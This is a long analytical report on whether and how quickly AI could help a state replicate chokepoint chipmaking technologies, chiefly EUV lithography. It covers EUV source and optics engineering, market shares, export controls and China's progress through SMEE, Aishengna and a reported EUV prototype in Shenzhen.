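# How fast AI could help a leading power reproduce EUV lithography and other chokepoint technologies

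## What is a chokepoint technology, and what would count as replicating one?

A chokepoint technology is an essential production input that very few suppliers, in very few countries, can provide. Whoever controls it, the chokepoint holder, has bargaining power over everyone who needs it because they can threaten to withhold it. Advanced computer chips depend on several such inputs. The best known is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints a chip's finest circuit patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV machines. High-bandwidth memory, the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking and some less famous tools come from almost as few places.

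The holders' bargaining power lasts only until someone else can make the same things. An AI-leading power, meaning a state whose AI systems are well ahead of everyone else's, might use those systems to speed up the engineering. How much time it could save depends first on what it would have to achieve.

A large market share alone does not make a technology a chokepoint. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives the example of wafer handlers, which move silicon discs around a factory. Japan had 88 percent of that market, but the technology is fairly simple and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make handlers, so buyers could probably find other suppliers. American firms sell 96 percent of chip design software, but Lin doubts that design will stay easy to control, because software and designs cross borders more easily than heavy equipment.

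### How an AI accelerator is made, and who supplies each step

An AI accelerator is the processor that does most of the arithmetic when a data centre trains or runs an AI model. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, in the United States, first lay out its circuits with design software and license some ready-made blocks of circuitry, chiefly from American firms and from ARM, a Japanese-owned company based in Britain. A mask maker then writes each layer of the design onto a plate called a mask.

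The masks go to a chip factory, or fab, which for the most advanced AI chips is usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan. The fab builds the chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by repeating a cycle of steps many times. A deposition tool lays down a film of material, and a machine called a track coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine passes light through the mask, or reflects light off it, to print the pattern in the resist. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film underneath, cleaning tools strip off the leftover resist, and a polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer. Inspection and measurement tools, many of them from the American company KLA, detect faults along the way. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for tighter export controls, counts more than 80 lithography steps for a modern 7-nanometre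 chip.

Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, lead in deposition and etching. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them, and it and Screen, also Japanese, make nearly all the tracks. Lithography is even more concentrated. ASML's EUV machines cost $150 million to $400 million each and contain more than 100,000 parts. ASML also ships about 90 percent of the machines for the older method, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), which uses 193-nanometre light and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Nikon of Japan makes the rest.

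A logic chip can compute only as fast as data reach it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data quickly because manufacturers stack the memory chips, wire them vertically and place them right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, control the market. The last step, advanced packaging, joins logic and memory into one module.

China supplies little of the most advanced equipment but much of the raw material. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group report in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) that China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals. Chipmaking tools contain rare-earth magnets, and nearly all the refined dysprosium and terbium in such magnets comes from China.

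The table gives shares of the world market. The figures for design software, circuit blocks, masks and tracks come from Lin, those for HBM from Goujon and colleagues, and the rest from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

| Input | Shares of the world market | Year of data |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States 96% | about 2021 |
| Licensed circuit blocks | United States 52%, United Kingdom 43% | about 2021 |
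| Advanced masks | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% | about 2021 |
| Tracks for coating photoresist | Japan 96% | about 2021 |
| Lithography machines, all kinds | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 |
| Deposition tools | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 |
| Dry etching tools | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 |
| Tools for advanced packaging | United States 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% | 2024 |
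| Testers for simple chips | China 69%, United States 16% | 2024 |
| HBM | South Korea about 85%, United States about 15% | 2026 |

China's market share is highest in the simplest tools and below 1 percent in atomic layer deposition, the most demanding kind of deposition. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* relies on an analysis by the research firm Bernstein to make a similar point, that a segment's complexity predicts China's progress better than the export controls on it do. Market share is a rough guide to ability, though. CSET warns that it lags behind innovation, and CSET's data leave out tools that conglomerates build only for their own use.

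### Who restricts what

The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and added the best DUV machines in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. In September 2024 it extended the controls to more immersion machines and to measurement and inspection tools. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend the ban to most of the remaining DUV machines. The United States has controlled exports of chipmaking equipment since 2022 and bans sales of HBM to China, and Japan has its own list of restricted tools. The United States has somewhat loosened its rules on finished AI chips. On 13 January 2026, according to Geopolitical Monitor, the Commerce Department moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case licensing. China restricted exports of gallium and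 germanium in 2023. In October 2025 it announced licensing requirements for magnets and magnet products anywhere in the world with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese dysprosium or terbium, then postponed the rule for a year under a trade truce.

### From a working machine to a production line

Chipmakers call each generation of their process a node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number is a label, not a measured length, and it does not show which machines made the chip. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 that it made without EUV machines. It used multipatterning, which prints one layer in several passes on an immersion DUV machine to get finer features than one exposure allows.

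Multipatterning's main drawback is that it lowers yield, the share of chips that work at the end of production. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography tools at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. At 40 percent, a fab needs twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

Size makes the problem worse. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall at random over the wafer, and a chip of area A escapes them with probability

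Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose that a phone processor of one square centimetre has a yield of 60 percent. An AI processor six times as large, from the same production line, would have a yield of 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 5 percent. Manufacturers soften the loss by designing large chips that still work with some parts switched off, but they cannot remove it. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to SMIC's newest process, N+3. The firm's analysts took apart a Huawei phone processor and concluded that SMIC can make such a chip at production quality. They expect yields too low for AI chips in data centres.

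Before relying on a new tool or material, a chipmaker puts it through qualification, a long trial to prove that it works reliably in the production line. Only then can high-volume manufacturing begin, which is continuous commercial production at competitive yield, speed and reliability. Much of what a factory needs to get from qualification to high-volume manufacturing is tacit knowledge, know-how that people and teams have not written down and often could not. A typical example is an experienced engineer's sense of which setting to adjust when the yield drops.

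### A ladder of milestones

Replication means reaching the same function in commercial production without the original supplier. Six milestones mark the way there and beyond.

1. Physical effect shown: a laboratory produces the underlying phenomenon, for example light of 13.5 nanometres.
2. Prototype: engineers assemble a complete machine, or a complete memory stack, and it runs.
3. First working chips: somebody uses it to make chips that function, at whatever cost and yield.
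4. Pilot production: a chipmaker runs it on a small line, learns how often it fails, and takes it through qualification.
5. High-volume manufacturing: chipmakers depend on it around the clock and make money with it.
6. Production at a scale that matters: output is so large that the original holder could no longer do serious harm by withholding its own supply.

On this definition, a technology counts as replicated once it reaches high-volume manufacturing, but the old holder keeps much of its bargaining power until the new producer's output is large enough to matter. The gap between those two points can be large. TSMC's capacity below 7 nm is more than 11 times the entire 7 nm capacity of Huawei and SMIC, according to Goujon and colleagues.

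The scarcest input also limits how much of the finished product a country can make. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough logic dies (single chips cut from a wafer) for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend accelerators in 2027 on pessimistic assumptions, and for more than 6 million if half the dies work and Huawei devotes half of the 7 nm capacity to them. They expect the domestic supply of HBM to keep the number of finished accelerators below that. A country that has replicated one chokepoint technology may therefore gain little from it while it still lacks another.

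Reports about China's progress often seem to contradict one another because they refer to different milestones or different machines. ASML's shares fell in the summer of 2026 on news, relayed by Semafor, that a Chinese state-backed company was starting to mass-produce lithography machines. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) had judged in June that China's EUV prototypes (news reports place one in Shenzhen) were most likely far from reliable or fully functional. Tom's Hardware put the domestic share of lithography equipment in China at around 18 percent and the domestic share of EUV at zero. CSET reports that China's main lithography company has 4 percent of the world market for i-line machines, which are used for older generations of chips, and that China has made almost no gains in lithography as a whole.

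All four statements can be true together. "Lithography machine" covers everything from i-line to EUV, and a company can begin series production of one kind while a prototype of another barely works. A share of China's market also differs from a share of the world market.

Estimates of how many years China is behind need similar care. CEIAS places China's logic process three to five years behind TSMC's, and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, three to four years behind the global leaders. Both estimates measure gaps between chips, and SMIC and CXMT make theirs largely with foreign tools. China could need much longer to build those tools itself.

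### Copying, substituting and going around

A state replicates a chokepoint technology if it copies it or substitutes for it. Copying means building the same kind of machine or material on the same principles. Substituting means using a different design that does the same job, such as another way of generating 13.5-nanometre light or another resist chemistry. Engineers could also go around the technology by changing the chip or the process so that they no longer need it. That would not be replication, but it could weaken the holder just as much if the result is good enough.

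Multipatterning already lets chipmakers work around EUV, but it is slower and more expensive. The dozen or so most critical layers of a 7 nm chip need two to four exposures each. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many hours of lithography per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. It also cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. Multipatterning also leaves fabs dependent on ASML, which makes most of the immersion machines as well. These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML staff.

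Some products suit this approach better than others. The Chinese company YMTC makes flash memory that gets its density from stacked layers, so it needs little advanced lithography and relies more on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are stronger. More than half of YMTC's tools are reportedly Chinese-made. Huawei hopes to do something comparable for processors by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic two years earlier, on a much denser node.

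### Two cases

The first case is a United States that leads in AI. Most of the chokepoint technologies it lacks are held by firms in friendly places, namely the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Goujon and colleagues use market shares to score positions in semiconductors from 0 to 4, and give the United States 0.7, its partners 2.5 and China 0.6. The score shows how much the American position depends on allies, although it averages only equipment, materials and fabrication and so omits chip design, where the United States is strongest. American firms can still buy what those allies sell, and the allies need American inputs, such as the light sources that Cymer of California makes for ASML's machines. The United States therefore has good access to the technology and little urgent reason to duplicate it. Its dependence on Chinese minerals is more of a concern, and a rare-earth mine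 outside China takes about eight years on average to open.

The second case is China, which has capable AI, may one day lead in it, and is cut off by allied export controls. Since 2023 its best models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months on a composite index of AI benchmarks. China has strong reasons to try to replicate EUV, and it has a state chip fund of $47.5 billion and, by one estimate that Hindustan Times cites, at least 340 DUV machines already in its fabs. But it cannot legally buy an EUV machine to study. The controls also limit its AI developers' computing power, which slows progress on the AI that might help China replace the technology it cannot buy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States lies mainly in computing resources.

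## How does an EUV machine work, and which parts are hardest to reproduce?

An EUV machine is a projector. It shrinks the pattern on a mask to a quarter of its size and prints it on a wafer, one rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. The finest feature it can print, which engineers call the critical dimension (CD), follows from a short formula:

CD = k₁λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ accounts for the rest of the process. In *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, Shintake (2024) assumes a k₁ of 0.27 for immersion DUV and 0.36 for EUV. With these values, an immersion machine using 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35 prints features of about 39 nanometres, while a standard EUV machine using 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33 prints features of about 15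 nanometres.

EUV light has such a short wavelength that nearly every material absorbs it, including air and glass. The machine therefore has to work in a near-vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Even good mirrors absorb about 30 percent of the light at each reflection. Very little light reaches the wafer, which is why ASML has worked so hard to make the source brighter.

### Tin droplets and laser pulses

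ASML's *Light and lasers* describes how the company's machines make EUV light. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, about 25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across, into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. The source repeats this 50,000 times a second, or 60,000 in ASML's latest commercial models.

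The tin droplets must be identical and arrive on time. In *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017) give the tolerances their team works to at Cymer, ASML's light-source company in San Diego. Each droplet must stay within 2 microns of its path. The generator breaks a continuous jet of tin into about five million tiny drops a second, and roughly a hundred of these merge in flight to form each full-sized droplet. The full-sized droplets travel about 1.5 millimetres apart, so the explosion of one can deform the next. Engineers can widen the gap by speeding up the droplets, but this requires higher gas pressure behind the tin.

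The drive laser is a carbon dioxide laser with a wavelength of 10.6 microns and a power of more than 20 kilowatts. Its light does not heat liquid tin efficiently. Laser light and plasma interact most strongly near a critical density of electrons, which is roughly

n = 1.1 × 10²¹ / λ² per cubic centimetre,

with λ in microns. For this laser it comes to about 10¹⁹, the figure that *Controlling ion kinetic energy distributions in laser produced plasma sources* (2018) gives, and liquid tin has thousands of times as many atoms in the same volume. The first pulse therefore has to spread the tin out before the second one arrives. In Cymer's early tests this raised the conversion efficiency, the share of laser energy that becomes usable EUV light, from about 1 percent to about 2.5 percent. Later refinements took it above 5 percent.

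The optics cannot collect all the light from a plasma that is too large, which limits how far engineers can spread the tin. If the first pulse hits the droplet off centre, the pancake tilts and its shape no longer suits the second pulse. The tilted surface can also reflect light back towards the laser and make it unstable, according to *Laser-to-droplet alignment sensitivity relevant for laser-produced plasma sources of extreme ultraviolet light* (2018).

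### The collector mirror

A large curved mirror called the collector gathers the light. It is shaped like part of an ellipsoid, so light from one focus, where the tin explodes, converges at the other. This second point, called the intermediate focus, is at a small opening between the source and the scanner, which does the printing. A collector from ASML's first generation of sources covered 44 percent of the directions in which the plasma emits light.

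The collector mirror sits right next to the exploding tin, where fast ions can damage its coating and tin that settles on it absorbs light. Cymer protects it with thin hydrogen gas, which slows the ions and cools the area around the plasma. The hydrogen also cleans the mirror, because single hydrogen atoms combine with tin to form stannane (SnH₄), a gas that pumps can remove. But stannane breaks down when it touches tin-covered surfaces and puts the tin back, so fresh hydrogen has to keep flowing. The gas absorbs up to 20 to 30 percent of the EUV light, a loss the designers accept.

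Fomenkov and colleagues reported in 2017 that their collector mirrors lost about 0.4 percent of their reflectivity per billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is about 1.7 percent per day of continuous firing. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that sources now typically run for well over a year before the mirror needs replacing. A short laboratory run does not test how long the mirror lasts, however bright the source is.

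### Mirrors, mask and wafer

Inside the scanner, a group of four mirrors called the illuminator shapes the light and spreads it evenly over the mask. For the newest machines, which have a higher numerical aperture, the German optics company Zeiss reduced the number of mirrors in this group to three.

Each mirror has a coating of more than 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. A single layer reflects very little light, but if the thicknesses are right, the reflections from all the layers reinforce one another. In theory such a coating can reflect at most 74 percent of the light, and the record was 70.3 percent when van Gerven (2017) described the technology. The mirror's shape matters as much as its coating. Gradual departures from the ideal shape distort the image and worsen overlay, the accuracy with which each layer of the chip lands on the one below, while finer roughness scatters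 light into areas that should stay dark (Zeiss, EUVL Symposium slides, 2007). If a mirror were the size of Germany, its surface could deviate by only a tenth of a millimetre, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026).

The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern etched into an absorbing layer on top. Even a tiny flaw in it can print onto the wafer and ruin chips. A thin film called a pellicle keeps dust far enough from the mask that specks are out of focus and do not print. Masks are a separate bottleneck for anyone who copies the scanner. Gilli and colleagues report that two or three companies, including Hoya and AGC of Japan, make the blank plates, and that Lasertec, also Japanese, has a near-monopoly on the tools that inspect masks with 13.5-nanometre light.

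Six more mirrors project the pattern onto the wafer. The machine exposes a narrow strip at a time while the mask and wafer move in step. The mask moves four times as fast as the wafer because the optics shrink the image by a factor of four. Throughout the exposure, the wafer has to stay within a depth of focus of only about λ/NA², or 120 nanometres. Heat makes this harder because warm mirrors distort the image. Some infrared light from the drive laser also gets through the optics, and Shintake notes that it heats the wafer and makes overlay harder to control.

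### How much light reaches the wafer

After the collector and the intermediate focus, the light reflects off eleven surfaces: four illuminator mirrors, the mask and six projection mirrors. If each surface reflects 70 percent of the light, the scanner passes 0.70¹¹, or about 2 percent. At 68 percent reflectivity it passes 1.4 percent, which is 27 percent less. A rival with the less reflective coatings would need a source about 38 percent more powerful to print at the same speed.

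This simplified calculation assumes that every surface reflects equally well, and it ignores filters and other losses. With Shintake's more cautious figure of 65 percent per reflection, 0.9 percent of the light remains after eleven reflections. Laser Focus World's *OPTICS FOR SCANNING* also puts transmission through the whole optical path at less than 1 percent.

The stated power of an EUV source depends on where engineers measure it. A measurement at the plasma counts all the usable EUV light that the tin gives off, while one at the intermediate focus counts only the light that the collector has gathered and the gas has let through. ASML quotes the lower figure, measured at the intermediate focus. In Cymer's 2017 design, 20 kilowatts of laser power at 5 percent conversion made about 1,000 watts of EUV light, of which about 200 reached the intermediate focus. Tom's Hardware's *China startup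 demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that the Chinese company Langdao Silex measured its prototype's 15 watts at the plasma. If so, and if the prototype loses the same share of light as Cymer's design, about 3 watts would reach the intermediate focus.

Source power sets the time it takes to expose a wafer:

exposure time = (dose × wafer area) / (source power × transmission)

The dose is the energy that the photoresist needs per unit of area. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a standard wafer of about 707 square centimetres needs 21 joules in total. If the scanner passes 1 percent of the light, a source of 250 watts at the intermediate focus delivers that energy to the wafer in about 8.5 seconds, and a source of 15 watts takes about 141 seconds.

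This example is also simplified. Real machines are slower because they also have to load and measure each wafer and move it from one field to the next. The assumed transmission of 1 percent is probably too high. Fomenkov and colleagues calculate that printing 100 wafers an hour requires about 0.55 watts at the wafer and 200 watts at the intermediate focus, which implies a transmission of only about 0.28 percent. At that transmission, the 250-watt source needs about half a minute per wafer and the 15-watt source about eight and a half minutes. ASML's newer NXE:3800E seems to do better, since it can print 220 wafers an hour at the same dose, or one every 16 seconds, according to SemiWiki's *ASML delivers cutting edge new chipmaking tool*. ASML does not publish the transmission of its optics.

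Lowering the dose would save time, but too low a dose causes defects. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, the number landing on each spot varies proportionally more by chance, and some features fail to form. Shintake cites a requirement that fewer than 3 in 100 billion electrical contacts fail.

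### From 10 watts to 1,000

In 2007, the sources in ASML's early demonstration machines produced about 10 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. They made plasma with an electrical discharge instead of a laser. When ASML switched to laser-driven tin droplets, the power fell at first. ASML's *Our business strategy* lists 1 watt for the 2010 prototype.

In the first droplet sources at customers' sites, the tin droplet served as one of the two mirrors a laser needs at its ends, so the laser fired by itself whenever a droplet crossed the beam. This solved the timing problem, but engineers could not control the shape of the pulse. Only about 0.8 percent of the 8 kilowatts that hit the droplets became EUV light, and Cymer had to hold back almost half of the output as a reserve to even out weak pulses. Customers got up to 10 watts. *Light sources for EUV lithography at the 22-nm node and beyond* (Fomenkov,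 Brown and colleagues, 2012) gives 20 watts for the first generation, probably because that figure includes the reserve.

Cymer then switched to a small seed laser with a chain of amplifiers, which raised the EUV power to 30 watts. The flattening pulse brought it to 50 watts by 2013. The lenses that focused the beam performed poorly when higher laser power heated them, so Cymer replaced them with mirrors. It also added a fourth amplifier. By early 2016, a modified source with a better seed laser held 210 watts for an hour. The laser was by then about two and a half times as powerful as in 2011, and the source converted laser light to EUV about six times as efficiently.

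| Year | Power | What had reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 10 W | Demonstration machines with a discharge source |
| 2010 | 1 W | First prototype with tin droplets |
| 2011 | up to 10 W | Sources at several customers' sites |
| 2014 | more than 40 W | First NXE:3300 machines |
| 2015–16 | 210 W | One-hour run on a modified source |
| 2018 | 250 W | Sources for volume production, 125 wafers an hour |
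| 2022 | 500 W | Prototype |
| 2024 | more than 500 W | Source for the NXE:3800E |
| 2025 | 1,000 W | Demonstration in San Diego |

The 2024 figure comes from *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The most powerful source in industrial use now delivers 600 watts (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). For the 1,000-watt demonstration, ASML raised the droplet rate to 100,000 a second, strengthened the laser pulses and improved droplet shaping, which now takes two pulses before the main one.

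ASML expects the 1,000-watt source to be ready for mass production by 2030. A spokesperson told heise online's *EUV Lithography* that the tests so far are a research milestone, not a commercial one, because the scanner also has to withstand the extra power for years and move its masks faster. Reliability improved along with power. The 2012 sources were available for use 70 percent of the time. *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing* (Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov, 2021) reports 92 percent availability at 250 watts, with more than 85 scanners installed in customers' factories.

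### Why good parts can still fail together

Gilli and colleagues, who study military technology, argue that the central challenge is making every part perform despite the heat, vibration, contamination and electromagnetic interference from the parts around it, rather than building any single component. Even passing traffic can shake a machine out of tolerance unless its builders isolate it from vibration.

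Cymer's engineering papers support this view, since almost every improvement to the source made something else worse. A stronger laser makes more EUV light, but it also heats and thins the hydrogen, so more tin reaches the collector. More hydrogen protects the collector but absorbs more of the light. Delivering more power to the scanner also heats its mirrors.

Some simple arithmetic shows how parts that all meet their specifications can add up to a machine that does not. Suppose that ten components each shift the printed pattern by up to 0.5 nanometres, and that the specification allows each of them this much. If the shifts are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total is

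√10 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 nanometres.

Ten positioning errors of 0.5 nanometres each add up to 5 nanometres if a shared cause, such as slightly warm cooling water, pushes them all in the same direction. Testing the components separately would not reveal whether their errors share a cause. Small failure rates also add up. If a machine needs 100 modules to work at once, and each works 99.9 percent of the time and fails independently, the machine runs only about 90 percent of the time.

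ASML's machines measure and correct the remaining errors, using more than 100,000 sensors and actuators (devices that move or adjust something). ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* describes how that model measures each wafer and adjusts the optics and stages to match. Engineers need to know how the whole machine behaves when it drifts, both to program such corrections and to find faults, because a misplaced pattern could be caused by a warm mirror, a warm wafer or a vibrating stage.

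### The hardest parts

ASML says it buys about 80 percent of its materials from outside suppliers. Gilli and colleagues put the number of suppliers at about 5,000 and the number of parts, including those inside subsystems, at roughly 700,000. Zeiss makes the optics. Trumpf, a German laser maker, developed the drive laser in close cooperation with ASML and Zeiss, according to its *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*. ASML and its suppliers set the specifications together and revise them until the parts work together. A country copying the machine without these firms would have to work out the specifications for each part itself, as well as make the parts.

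The optics are probably the hardest component to reproduce. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that they remain one of the biggest hurdles, and the calculations above suggest why. A small loss of reflectivity at each surface compounds over eleven surfaces. More source power can make up for that loss, but it cannot correct a distorted image. For the light source, the difficult step is turning a working laboratory model into one that delivers hundreds of watts steadily for months with a clean collector. Ahn says that controlling particles and managing the hydrogen inside the machine takes decades of accumulated know-how. There is less public discussion of the illuminator and the stages, so outsiders can say less about how hard they are to copy.

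Integrating the parts is harder still, and it has to come last. A well-funded state could develop mirrors, lasers and stages at the same time in different institutes, but its engineers could start to learn how these disturb one another only after putting them together. They would also need wafers from a real production line to find the faults that appear after months of use. ASML's customers gave it that opportunity early. Chipmakers used Cymer's 10-watt sources, which were far too weak for mass production, to develop their processes five to seven years before suitable machines arrived.

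## What have China's toolmakers reproduced so far, and how long did it take?

China has been trying to build its own chipmaking tools for more than twenty years, so its record is the best evidence of how long replication takes. The results differ greatly by tool. Chinese machines for etching, deposition and cleaning sell well. Chinese immersion DUV machines are only now being tested in fabs, and China's one known EUV machine had made no working chips when news of it came out. Much of the news about lithography comes from unnamed insiders or from companies seeking investors, so it matters who made each claim.

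### SMEE and the simpler lithography machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002. Its task under the 863 Program, a state technology plan, was to build a dry ArF machine, which uses the same 193-nanometre light as immersion DUV but has no water under the lens. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes what followed. SMEE fell well short, and the government started a second programme in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a machine that used 248-nanometre light from krypton fluoride (KrF), then discontinued it because chipmakers showed little interest. It built a prototype ArF machine for the 90 nm node in 2011 and has sold hardly any since. Only its i-line machines, which use 365-nanometre light, sold steadily. Most of SMEE's machines seem to have gone into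 packaging, where the patterns are much coarser, and SMEE spun off that business in 2025.

Chinese chipmakers did not trust SMEE's more advanced machines. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had tested the country's lithography tools, but that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fabs. An unnamed industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* said that for about ten years SMEE had kept promising a 28 nm machine within six months. The expert had also heard rumours that the 90 nm machine worked so badly that chipmakers kept buying from ASML.

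Rumours of a 28 nm breakthrough kept returning. An SMEE shareholder announced one online in December 2023 but soon deleted the post. Two years later, a government contract for SMEE's SSC800/10 machine set off more speculation because its name resembles that of the SSA800, SMEE's planned 28 nm machine. The SSC800 seems to be simpler. SMEE showed a model of it at a Shanghai trade fair in November 2026, and HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* describes it as a dry machine on a platform for i-line and KrF light.

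SMEE says several of these dry machines have run for long periods on the production lines of leading Chinese logic and memory makers, which it did not name. In *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, the state-run Global Times reports SMEE's claim that these machines have processed more than 10 million wafers and are in working order over 92 percent of the time. More than 90 percent of the key parts are supposedly Chinese. SMEE concedes that its machines still trail the best foreign ones in overlay and speed.

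The 10 million wafers may have gone through only a few machines. A machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 92 percent of the time processes about 1.2 million a year, so eight machines could reach the total in about a year if SMEE counts every pass of a wafer through a machine. Five months earlier, AI Futures Project had judged that SMEE had failed to break into the main part of chip production. If SMEE's account is right, it has now reached high-volume manufacturing with a kind of machine that ASML first sold in 1991.

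### An immersion machine on trial

Yuliangsheng, probably founded in 2022, built the first serious Chinese immersion machine. It belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of Huawei and receives funding from the Shenzhen city government. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing the machine for the 28 nm node, and that mass production could start as early as 2027.

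In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines. It planned to build about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, for SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times). A source told Reuters that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

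According to company records, Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and two state-owned shareholders, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work. All information about its machines comes from unnamed sources, whose accounts differ slightly. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that chipmakers were testing them. Reuters had reported only that deliveries were expected during the year. In November, *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, still described the five deliveries as a forecast.

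In both accounts, the machines are in pilot production. "Mass production" in the headlines means only that Aishengna is building machines in series. Reuters' source said the machine needs further testing and is far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan Chase analysts warned investors not to confuse a handful of machines with tools fit for high-volume manufacturing.

Most parts of the new machines are Chinese, but some critical ones still come from Japan, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, which recounts a report by The Information. Delays at Chinese suppliers are holding back output in 2026. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines that year and plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to roughly 170. Aishengna's targets would equal about 4 percent of ASML's output in 2026 and 12 percent in 2027, and its machines are less productive than ASML's.

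Reports often add that the machine can reach 7 nm by multipatterning, but that depends on its overlay, which is how accurately it aligns one exposure with another. Suppose a machine prints lines 20 nm wide with their centres 80 nm apart, and a second exposure adds a line in the middle of each gap. All the gaps should then be 20 nm wide, but if the second exposure lands 4 nm off, they alternate between 16 and 24 nm. With a single exposure, the same error would move all the lines together and leave the gaps unchanged. A machine that prints good 28 nm chips may therefore be too inaccurate for 7 nm ones.

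China took 23 years from the founding of SMEE to get an immersion machine into a chipmaker's trials. Its pace looks better when counted from the first KrF machine. ASML sold its first KrF machine in 1991 and shipped its first immersion machine 13 years later, in 2004. SMEE had a KrF machine by 2011, and SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine 14 years later. This second comparison is generous to China, because ASML had to find out whether immersion would work at all and the Chinese machines still contain Japanese parts.

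### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The most advanced Chinese EUV project known to outsiders is a secret one that Reuters described in December 2025, in an investigation that Daily Sabah published as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). A team that includes former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The team first tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machines, then built a much larger one to get more power. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. The machine produces EUV light but had not made any working chips at the time of the report. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

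The builders depended heavily on foreign parts. They salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the real buyer. They also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and those who reassemble a component successfully get a bonus.

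The optics are the weakest part of the prototype. A state institute in Changchun found a way to bring EUV light into the optical system, which made the machine operational. But the mirrors still need a lot of work, and the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

Nearly all of this comes from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, with a third or fourth source for some details. Reuters was able to check some of the background, and found recruitment policies, patent filings on EUV light sources by a former ASML department head, and auction listings for older ASML lithography equipment in China as late as October 2025. The Chinese authorities and Huawei did not respond. ASML said it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

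If the account is accurate, China has reached the prototype stage with help from the supplier it wants to replace. Salvaged parts let engineers start learning how the whole machine behaves before Chinese firms can make every component. But scrap and second-hand purchases can't sustain series production, so each foreign part still needs a Chinese equivalent.

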